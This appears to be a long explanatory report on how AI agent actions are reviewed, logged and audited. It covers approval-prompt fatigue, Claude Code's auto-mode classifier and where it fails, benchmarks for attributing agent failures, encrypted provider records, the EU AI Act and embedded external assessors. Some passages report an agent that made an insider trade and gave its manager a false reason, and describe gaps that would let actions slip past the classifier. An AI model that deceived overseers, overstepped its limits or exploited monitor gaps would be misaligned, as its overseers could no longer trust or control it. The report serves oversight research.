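Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires planting errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

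The testers rejected it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the *classifier*, a separate model that reviews tool calls in Claude Code's auto mode, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
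| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and the classifier together would have been only slightly safer here than the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, or about 5%, so together they would have blocked 943 commands instead of 937.

Fatigue made testers even less likely to reject dangerous commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the contract agent asked the manager to approve all 60 emails, the manager would be similarly tired by the last ten or so. Asking only about the three that leave the company would be a better use of the manager's attention.

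The exact figures are open to doubt, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and many people are more careful with their own files. Knowing that somebody was evaluating them, however, may have made the testers more careful. The study concerned shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), which are harder to judge at a glance than an email to a named person.

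Anthropic's article doesn't report how long the testers spent on each prompt or how much they trusted the agent, so it is unclear whether those who missed the command misjudged it or never read it. A clearer prompt may help if they misjudged it, but people who have stopped reading prompts need fewer of them.

### When a classifier approves the actions

Many Claude Code users no longer see most of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code have started in *auto mode* on every plan since version 2.1.283, so the classifier decides most requests that users previously had to approve. Users and administrators can choose another starting mode. Manual mode is still the default for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law and, in current versions, for non-interactive runs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced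 that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, which extends the change to people who don't write code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later.
2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results and everything the agent has written in its own words.
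3. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking.
4. If that check flags the action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
5. After a block, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring back manual approvals.

A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about any it finds.

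Auto mode uses a classifier that doesn't get tired, so it is probably safer for someone who would otherwise click "approve" 97 times out of 100 or turn the prompts off. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, whereas the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5%. In one internal session, Claude was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand machines' worth of running jobs, and the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

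Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

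The first objection is that the classifier lets through some actions it should block. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

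In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts the argument about fatigue but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier allowed in the experiment. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned that test from Trajectory Labs, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. Willison doubts that any classifier could stop a software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in running its tests.

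For retrieved data, the biggest limitation is that the classifier never receives the tool results. Leaving them out protects it from planted instructions, but Anthropic acknowledges that if a user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it through a query or made it up. In the contract run, the manager asked for emails to contract owners, and each call sends an email to somebody's address. The classifier can't check whether the address came from the register or whether the contract expires before 1 March, and it can't detect that 80 contracts are missing.

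Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without stopping to ask clarifying questions, which gives people fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding. Anthropic tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

These positions can be reconciled. If a user writes an explicit "ask" rule for a tool, the harness prompts for approval even in auto mode. A company could, for example, let the classifier handle ordinary file commands but require a person to approve every email sent outside the company.

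### Finding the step that caused a failure

When live review misses a mistake, someone has to go back through the trace. Suppose an agent with several subagents reports that none of 40 contracts has unusual exit terms, and the manager later finds one that does. The trace has dozens of steps, several of which contain mistakes, and the reviewer has to work out which one caused the wrong answer.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give this question a precise form. Let *Z*(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of agent *i* at step *t*, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps proceed correctly from there. Call the result τ(*i*,*t*). The action was a *decisive error* if

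*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*,*t*)) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. In the contract example, a subagent skipped three contracts at step 4 because they failed to open, and the main agent misspelled a supplier's name at step 9. Step 4 is the decisive error because opening the three contracts would have fixed the answer, while correcting the name would not.

The researchers applied this definition in a dataset called Who&When, which has 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm had designed the team of agents in 126 of the runs, none of which had more than ten steps. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and lasted up to 130 steps.

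Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each run. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. To find out whether information was absent or the agent had missed it, they often had to visit the web pages the agent had used. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these through discussion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to do the same job in three ways. It could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

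| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best initial method found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases, only slightly better than guessing. Short logs raise this average, because even a guess has a fair chance of being right in a log of ten steps. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, where a person most needs help, the accuracy of all three methods fell almost to zero.

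Combining methods worked better. When GPT-4o first named the agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, it found the right step in 12.3% of the hand-designed system's failures, up from 7.9%. This used 70% more tokens than going through the log step by step.

A person may not need the exact step. On the same logs, reading everything at once came within five steps of the right one 43.1% of the time. The methods also did better across runs taken together than on single runs, and all three correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. That could help a developer decide what to repair first, but it wouldn't help a manager find out why one email went out.

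The definition assigns every failure to an agent, so it cannot attribute missing retrieved data to the software that removed it. In the original contract run, the search tool and the harness each removed 40 rows. The closest available label would be the agent that failed to ask for the rest, even though the developers of the tool and the harness had set the limits.

### Finding every error in a trace

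For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces of agents answering research questions and fixing software, all in a format based on OpenTelemetry. Four people with software engineering experience recorded the location, category and level of impact of every error they found. They found 841 errors, or nearly six per trace. Each trace took 30 to 40 minutes to label.

TRAIL's categories cover faults in the agent's reasoning and in the tool layer, such as failed logins, exceeded rate limits and badly described tools. Wrong formatting and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors. Failures of the surrounding systems were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that they can be catastrophic because an agent often can't recover from them.

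Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, scored about 11% overall for identifying both the location and category of errors, with 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the software traces. For location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. Nearly every model scored zero on one category, the loss of information or instructions from earlier in the run, which is the kind of loss that compaction causes.

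*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's annotators sometimes marked an error at the tool call and sometimes at the model call, even for related problems. Some error categories also overlap, such as deviating from the goal and not following instructions. A model can therefore lose points for a reasonable answer. The low joint scores probably understate how useful a model would be to a reviewer who only wants to know where to look.

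### Later results and what raised them

By October 2026, researchers were using the step-by-step method mainly as a baseline for newer ones. The scores for this unchanged method show how much better models have helped:

| Test of the step-by-step method | Algorithm-designed systems | Hand-designed system |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), three set-ups | 10.6–20.6% | 9.2–16.1% |
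| *ReCast* (2026), three models | 29.8–32.3% | 17.2–21.3% |
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |

On the harder logs, the highest of these scores is more than twice the 2025 figure, but the model still picks the wrong step about four times in five. Results also depend heavily on the model and the data. On a larger set of 2,226 runs, the same method scored from 9.0% to 44.5% across the three set-ups.

*DeFA* (2026) combines all 184 runs of Who&When and reports 22% to 27% accuracy in identifying the exact step, and about 60% in getting within three steps of it. The second figure is of limited use because a seven-step window covers most of a ten-step log, and about two thirds of the runs are that short. Zhang and colleagues excluded the short logs from their own test of near misses for this reason.

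Besides better models, specialist training and more reasoning also improve results. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a model with 8 billion parameters that beat larger general models on Who&When after training for this task. *StepFinder* (2026) trains a classifier to rank suspicious steps, which suits a reviewer willing to check the top three. On TRAIL, OpenAI's o3 scored higher on error categories when it could reason for longer.

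*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from the possibility that models contain information they fail to report. If so, reading a model's internal values could locate faults that the model doesn't name when asked, although customers of commercial models usually can't access those values.

Some of the progress may come from the datasets. *Structural Baselines Matter* finds that the position of the labelled step is the main confounder. If most labelled mistakes come early, a program that always picks an early step will score well without reading anything. The paper recommends reporting how far a method beats such a guess. It also cites studies arguing that labelling a single cause often makes no sense, because several steps contributed.

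An investigation depends at least as much on the available records as on the investigator. Many of these datasets contain only partial traces, and a method's results can change when it gets the full trace. In the 240-run comparison described earlier, fuller records allowed a program to locate almost every planted fault, though the researchers had designed the records around those faults. A company that struggles to find causes should probably improve its logs before it looks for a better investigator.

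An auditor can use replay to test a suspected cause by correcting the step and rerunning everything after it, as the definition of a decisive error requires. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that trade shares and other assets, cites tests in which leading models repeated their decision on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. An agent that makes a mistake in seven runs out of ten would succeed in the other three without any correction, so the auditor needs several reruns with the correction and several without it.

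### Tools that return false data without an error

All these methods rely on a mistake being visible in the trace, and sometimes none is. With the outdated copy of the register described earlier, for example, the search appears successful, an approval prompt for the resulting email would show a polite and accurate-looking message, and a reader of the log would find nothing wrong.

TRAIL has categories for an agent that invents a tool's output or misunderstands it, but none for a working tool that returns false data. Who&When has no label for failures caused by a tool. Scores on these datasets are therefore weak evidence of how often a reviewer would catch false data from a working tool.

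Research on trading agents gives some idea of the consequences, though most of it concerns deliberate manipulation. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which an attacker used look-alike letters and hidden text to change headlines on a single day, cutting annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. In another, 69% of the fake news items reached the agent's decision, and 26.7% changed the trade. In a third, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so an investigator who waits for a loss would miss many of the corrupted decisions.

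The survey illustrates such a failure with an invented trade. On day 1, a false headline reports an upgrade for Nvidia's shares. The agent stores a favourable opinion of the company in its memory, then orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 more on day 5. A loss on day 9 prompts a review. The agent's own log looks normal, but two outside records don't match it. The original news feed never carried the headline, and the broker's statement lists 2,800 shares instead of 3,000 because the broker filled only part of the second order.

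After finding the headline, the reviewer has to trace it forward to every decision that relied on it. Here, that includes both purchases but not the unrelated bond trade on day 4. The reviewer must also delete the opinion the agent stored, or the agent may buy again next week. Ren and colleagues found no study that tests whether a reviewer could do all this afterward.

For the contract agent, the equivalent is to check some rows against the signed contracts. Random checks often miss rare errors. If two of the 60 dates are wrong and the auditor checks ten contracts, the chance of finding at least one error is about 31%. At one minute per contract, checking all 60 takes an hour, which may be reasonable before a mailing with legal consequences.

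Checks that take less work can catch particular faults. The tool can return the date of the copy it read, so that a program can reject an old copy. The company can also keep a few test contracts in the register and change their expiry dates every day. If the search returns the expiry date that a test contract had yesterday, the tool is reading a stale copy. Neither check would reveal a date that somebody typed wrongly into the register.

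### How much one reviewer can read

Suppose a company's agents complete 200 runs a day with 20 actions each, and one person can spend six hours a day reading traces. The annotation times from Who&When and TRAIL give a rough idea of how far that person would get:

| Kind of review | Time per run | Runs per day | Share of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of a known failure, as in Who&When | 27.5 minutes | 13 | 6.5% |
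| Mark every error, as in TRAIL | 35 minutes | 10 | 5% |
| Glance at each action for ten seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 108 | 54% |

If one person can review 13 runs a day, reviewing all 200 daily runs would take 16 people. At 1,000 runs a day, one person would cover 1.3%. Even if a reviewer spent only ten seconds on each run, almost half of the 200 would go unread, and such a quick look would rarely reveal that an email had gone out after the wrong approval.

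These times may be too low for long runs. TRAIL's research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens when measured with OpenAI's tokenizer, or about 215,000 words at three quarters of a word per token. A trace of that length would take over 14 hours to read in full at 250 words a minute. A few very long traces raise the average, and much of the text repeats because each model call contains the earlier conversation. But even the shortest research trace would take about an hour, so annotators who finished in 30 to 40 minutes must have searched and skipped, as any reviewer would.

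The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because the contract agent's failures would probably take less time to judge than a web search across dozens of pages. A company should time its reviewers on its own traces before deciding how many people it needs.

Which runs a reviewer reads matters more than how fast they read. Suppose two of the day's 200 runs contain a serious violation. A reviewer who picks 13 at random has a 13% chance of opening at least one of them. If a program first flags 20 runs, including both bad ones, and the reviewer picks 13 of those, the chance rises to 89%. The program could flag emails sent outside the organization without approval, results that lose rows between the tool's output and the model's context, and answers that contain the word "all" when the retrieved result was cut off.

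Choosing only flagged runs also has a drawback, because reviewers would miss any kind of failure that the program doesn't check for. A reviewer might instead use ten of the 13 places for flagged runs and three for random ones. Over a month of 20 working days, that gives 60 random reviews, enough to notice a problem that affects one run in 20 but probably not one that affects one in 1,000.

### Letting a model read the logs

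A model can read all 200 traces overnight. The results above suggest that it is fairly good at finding the part of a trace where something went wrong, worse at naming the exact step, and weak at reviewing long runs and spotting forgotten instructions. It is also suited to questions about many runs at once, such as which subagent fails most often.

The reviewing model should work from the tool calls, results and approvals, not from the agent's closing message. An agent's account of its own work is not a reliable log. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trading agent made an insider trade and then gave its manager a false reason for it. Anthropic similarly leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its actions.

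Reviewing models can also rely on the wrong clues. In one simulation of a financial market, they used names that revealed each agent's role. Without these names, their detection scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple trained detector did better than they did. A company that tests a reviewing model should therefore change the names of tools and agents and check whether the findings stay the same.

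Human reviewers add the risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it. When a model names a single step as the cause of a failure on the hand-designed system in Who&When, it is usually wrong, but it can still give a fluent explanation. A reviewer who accepts this explanation may repair the wrong tool and close the case. Reviewers who approve findings all day could well end up approving nearly all of them, as users do with 97% of Claude Code's prompts, although nobody has shown this for log review.

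Ren and colleagues propose an *audit sub-agent* meant to limit these problems. Ordinary software keeps the records, reruns decisions and compares the agent's books with outside statements. A model then reads that evidence, reconstructs what happened and drafts findings. Each finding must cite its supporting records by identifier and state how strong each piece of evidence is. A person in the audit department signs off, starting from the cited records instead of the summary.

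The sub-agent can read the records but not change them, and it uses a different family of models from the agent under review, since two copies of one model may share the same weaknesses. For the contract run with the unapproved email, its output might look like this:

```text
draft finding   email 60 went to a consultant without approval
rule            outside emails need approval after a register search
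records         search 1; approvals A-1 and A-2; email call 60
confirmed by    mail server entry for email 60
not checked     whether anyone approved it outside the system
status          waiting for a reviewer
```

The reviewer can open five records in a few minutes, while reading the full trace might take half an hour. The line listing what the model did not check also matters, because the manager may have approved the third draft by phone.

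This design has not yet been tested. The survey suggests planting known faults and measuring how many affected decisions the sub-agent finds that ordinary checks miss. It also proposes measuring whether reviewers reach correct conclusions faster without simply deferring to the summary.

The company could build the ordinary checks first. A short program can find the unapproved email by comparing recipients with approvals, and will give the same answer every time. A model is worth adding for questions of meaning, such as whether one of the other 59 emails promised a renewal nobody had agreed to.

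## Auditing an assistant that another company runs

A program can find an unapproved email only if the company holds the records to compare. A company that runs its own harness can save every tool result, context and approval. Most assistants, however, run at least partly on their provider's servers, so an auditor depends on what the provider hands over. That varies with who is asking:

| Who is asking | What they can usually obtain | What usually stays out of reach |
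|---|---|---|
| A consumer | The conversation and its links | Tool results, the context and the full reasoning |
| A business customer | Everything its own software sends and receives, and any audit log the product offers | Text that the provider's servers fetched, cut or encrypted |
| A regulator | Documents and logs that a law entitles it to request | Records that no law requires anyone to keep |
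| An appointed assessor | Whatever its agreement with the provider allows | Anything outside the agreed scope |

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation also lets people request a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. This helps people find out what an assistant has stored about them. The purchasing manager couldn't use it to find out how many contracts reached the model, because the expiry date of a supplier's contract is not personal data about the manager.

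### Search results the customer cannot read

A business customer's access to retrieved data depends on where the tool runs. If the customer's own harness runs the contract search, the 100 rows pass through its software and the customer can save them. If the provider runs the tool, the customer gets only what the provider includes in its response.

Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a search that runs on Anthropic's servers and returns each page's address, title and date of last update in plain text, but encrypts the page's content. To continue the conversation, the customer's software must return the encrypted content unchanged, or the request fails. Anthropic's servers then decrypt the content and restore the results to Claude's context. The customer can also read up to 150 characters of each passage that Claude cites. Google Cloud's *Web search* also describes encrypted results for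 customers who use Claude through Google's cloud.

This would have changed the Tarnwell investigation. The auditor could read the line from Tarnwell's own page, because the report cited it. But the magazine snippet with the 96% target would be encrypted, because the report did not cite the magazine. A search of the trace for "96%" would find it only in the report, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the assistant had made the figure up. The auditor also couldn't run the substitution test, because nobody outside Anthropic can change 96% to 91% in the encrypted text.

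When Claude filters search results with code, the response includes the code's output and a label on each search identifying the code run that started it. An auditor can tell which script ran which search, but can't compare the script's output with the text it filtered.

A company can avoid the problem by connecting its own search service, so that results pass through its harness in plain text before they reach the model. It could also have the agent open important pages with Anthropic's web fetch tool, which returned readable results in the tests described earlier. Either option takes extra work, but the work is worthwhile for research that somebody may have to defend later.

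### Encrypted reasoning and history

Anthropic gives API users either a summary of Claude's reasoning or no reasoning text, depending on a setting, but never the raw reasoning. Either way, the response includes a *signature*, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back in later calls. Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, a Chinese edition of its guide to the feature, explains that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model does not receive the summary. The summary is therefore one more transformation, and it may leave out a step in the reasoning.

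AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning to customers and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries. The Chinese guide tells customers who need the full reasoning of a Claude 4 model to contact Anthropic's sales team.

Even a log on the user's own computer may contain no reasoning. Claude Code saves each session to disk. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening these files to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature, for which Anthropic holds the key, but no reasoning text.

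According to OpenAI's article on the Codex agent loop, OpenAI also encrypts conversation history when Codex compacts it. Its servers return an encrypted item in place of the older text, so an auditor can't compare the two to run the check for missing instructions described earlier. The company can only test the agent's behaviour. It could tell an agent not to email Halden, let the run continue through several compactions, and count how often the agent emails Halden anyway.

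For most audits, losing the compacted history is worse than losing the reasoning, because the history is part of the model's input and written reasoning doesn't reliably explain a decision. Losing the content of tool results is worse still, since an auditor needs it to check almost any factual claim.

Encryption also benefits privacy by letting a provider continue a conversation without storing it. The customer keeps the encrypted text, and the provider keeps only the key. A customer should save these encrypted fields even though it can't read them, because it may need them to resume or replay the run. It still depends on the provider to keep the key and the model available.

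### What business logs contain

Audit logs for business customers often answer questions about access better than questions about content. As of November 2025, Microsoft's record of a Copilot interaction could include:

- the user, the time and the application
- an identifier for each prompt and response, with a flag for any attempt to bypass the model's safety rules
- each file, email or site that Copilot accessed, with its sensitivity label and whether Copilot read, created or changed it
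- the plugins involved, including one that indicates a web search
- the model's name, version and provider.

If the purchasing manager asked Copilot about the contract register, this record would show that Copilot had read the spreadsheet, but not whether 140, 100 or 60 contracts reached the model. Each message has a field for its size, but Microsoft lists that field as unused, so an auditor can't use a sudden drop in size as a clue.

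The log for AWS's MCP server, described earlier, is more useful here because it can include the rows themselves. It also links calls to the sign-in session they came from, which helps an auditor tell apart two people who use the same agent. But AWS promises this logging only for tools that require authentication.

The table combines these sources with the earlier tests of web tools:

| Product | What the customer can read | What is encrypted or absent | Where the record is kept |
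|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, web search | Addresses, titles, dates and short cited passages | The rest of the results | In the response, which the customer can save |
| Claude API, web fetch | The tool result | Anything the tool removed | In the response |
| Claude API, reasoning | A summary, or nothing | The full reasoning | In the response, encrypted |
| OpenAI API | Search calls | The retrieved text, the full reasoning and Codex's compacted history | In the response, partly encrypted |
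| Gemini API, URL context | A status for each address and a token count | The page text in the context | In the response |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Files accessed, plugins and message identifiers | The passages read and the context | In Microsoft's audit system, with export |
| AWS MCP server | Requests and responses | Later changes by the host | In AWS's event history, or the customer's own storage |

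Some steps have no public documentation, including any default size limit in Claude's web fetch tool and GitHub Copilot's method of fetching pages.

Records also expire. Microsoft keeps its paid audit logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days. If an agent emails the wrong consultant on 15 January and the company finds out in August, the records of that email will be gone unless somebody has exported them. AWS customers can have log files delivered continuously to their own storage and choose how long to keep them.

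Some customers want *zero data retention*, an agreement that the provider won't store requests and responses after it has answered. Anthropic offers this for web search with most models, but not for the version that filters results with code. A company that requires zero retention would have to turn the filter off, so an audit of the filtered version would not apply to its setup. The company would also need a good log of its own, because it couldn't ask Anthropic for an old conversation.

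### When the provider changes the model

Ren and colleagues warn that vendors update hosted models, so a bank may not be running the configuration it validated. Likewise, a company whose contract assistant passed a test in March can't assume it would pass the same test in June. The company should record the exact model version with each run, if the provider reports it, and repeat its planted-fact tests on a schedule.

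Providers' descriptions of their models can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues cite an audit that used economic data from different months to find out how recent each model's knowledge was. For the 2026 models, the actual cutoff was three to six months earlier than the vendor had stated. The audit required only ordinary access, which suggests customers can check some claims from outside.

### Surveys of what providers disclose

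The 2025 AI Agent Index surveyed 30 agent products, looking for 45 types of information about each in public material and correspondence with developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the products and no information about outside testing for 23. For many of the business products, it couldn't establish from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

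Despite that last finding, the products may have such logs. A vendor may describe them only to paying customers, and products have changed since the survey. But a buyer who wants to compare several agents before signing a contract has little information, and should ask each vendor for a complete sample trace.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores model developers, not agent products, so an auditor could learn little from a good score about what an agent does with a customer's spreadsheet. The scoring is strict. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI scored zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, although it had named public information, partners, users and human trainers as sources.

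### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logs, but only for *high-risk* systems. These are mainly systems used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, or as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed and offers it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it in its work.

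| Duty | Who bears it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | Both, for the logs each controls | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Access for authorities (Article 21) | The provider, for the logs it controls | It must grant access to the logs after a reasoned request |
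| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | The provider designs for it, and the deployer assigns people | Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it |

The oversight rules explicitly mention automation bias, and deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager's approval of 60 emails would be poor evidence of compliance if the manager had not read them.

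The Act is much less specific about what a log must contain. Logging has to help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor how it operates. The Act lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't mention tool results, row counts or the model's context.

Suppose a company uses an assistant to rank 140 job applications, and the search tool passes on only 100. The 40 applicants left out would have a serious complaint. A log that could never reveal the loss seems hard to reconcile with the purpose of identifying risks, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to record how many applications went in. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short if an applicant complains after eight months.

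Of the two postponed dates mentioned earlier, December 2027 applies to the listed uses and August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The purchasing manager's assistant would normally fall outside them, because finding contracts and emailing their owners is not a listed use. The same is true of most general research and coding assistants. Even in a listed area such as hiring, the Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people.

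A company that changes a general assistant's purpose, for example by adapting it to rank job applicants, can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the logging duties itself. The original developer normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The company could then be legally responsible for a system whose search results and compacted history it can't read. It should settle access to records before it adapts the assistant, or choose a system in which its own harness runs the tools.

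### Logging standards and other laws

Technical standards could turn the Act's broad purposes into specific log fields. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the draft stage in 2025. It covers logging capabilities and a model for the information to record. The IETF drafts described earlier deal more directly with agents but have not been adopted as standards.

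Ren and colleagues explain that European rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms, monitor them in real time and keep records of their activity. These records let a supervisor establish what an agent ordered, but not why. The EU's markets regulator also holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from other companies.

US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. Excluding agents avoids setting detailed rules too early, but it leaves banks without an agreed list of records to demand from vendors.

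US state laws on frontier AI add little on this point. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it sets no requirements for tool logs. It also requires a developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets, to describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and to keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act also centres on safety frameworks and incident reports.

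### METR's access at Anthropic

Where the law gives no right to see internal records, a provider can still choose to give outsiders access. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had given employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in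 advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

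Readers can see that METR relied on redacted evidence, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Checking it would help because METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Reports like this can be published with less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to the models' raw reasoning. Apart from any redactions the report noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The difference may come from the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are especially valuable to competitors.

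### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can receive model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The assessments initially focus on models during training and internal use.

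| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls during training, testing or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the strength of its monitors |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI monitor and correct training |

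Each pilot has its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

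Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project with six weeks of access from early December. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

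Transluce itself says this is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to start the pilots voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

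### Do the assessors examine product data?

None of the assessors has said it will check how a product fetches, cuts or summarises a customer's data, such as whether an assistant drops rows from a spreadsheet or whether a web summary leaves out a clause.

Some of the work comes close. Apollo will examine what models do during internal use, which may include agents with tools, and METR will test whether monitors notice bad behaviour. A failure in either area could well affect products too. But these assessors look for models that act against their developers' intentions, whereas the purchasing manager's 80 contracts disappeared because of two size limits, without any misbehaviour by the model.

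METR's position at Anthropic is the most promising, because people with employee-like access could presumably ask how the company's harnesses treat tool results. Any findings might still have to leave out customer data, but a separate assessment with invented files would avoid that problem. An assessor could plant facts in a test register, run it through each product, and compare all four versions of the data, including the context that customers never see.

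### Reasons for withholding records, and the replies

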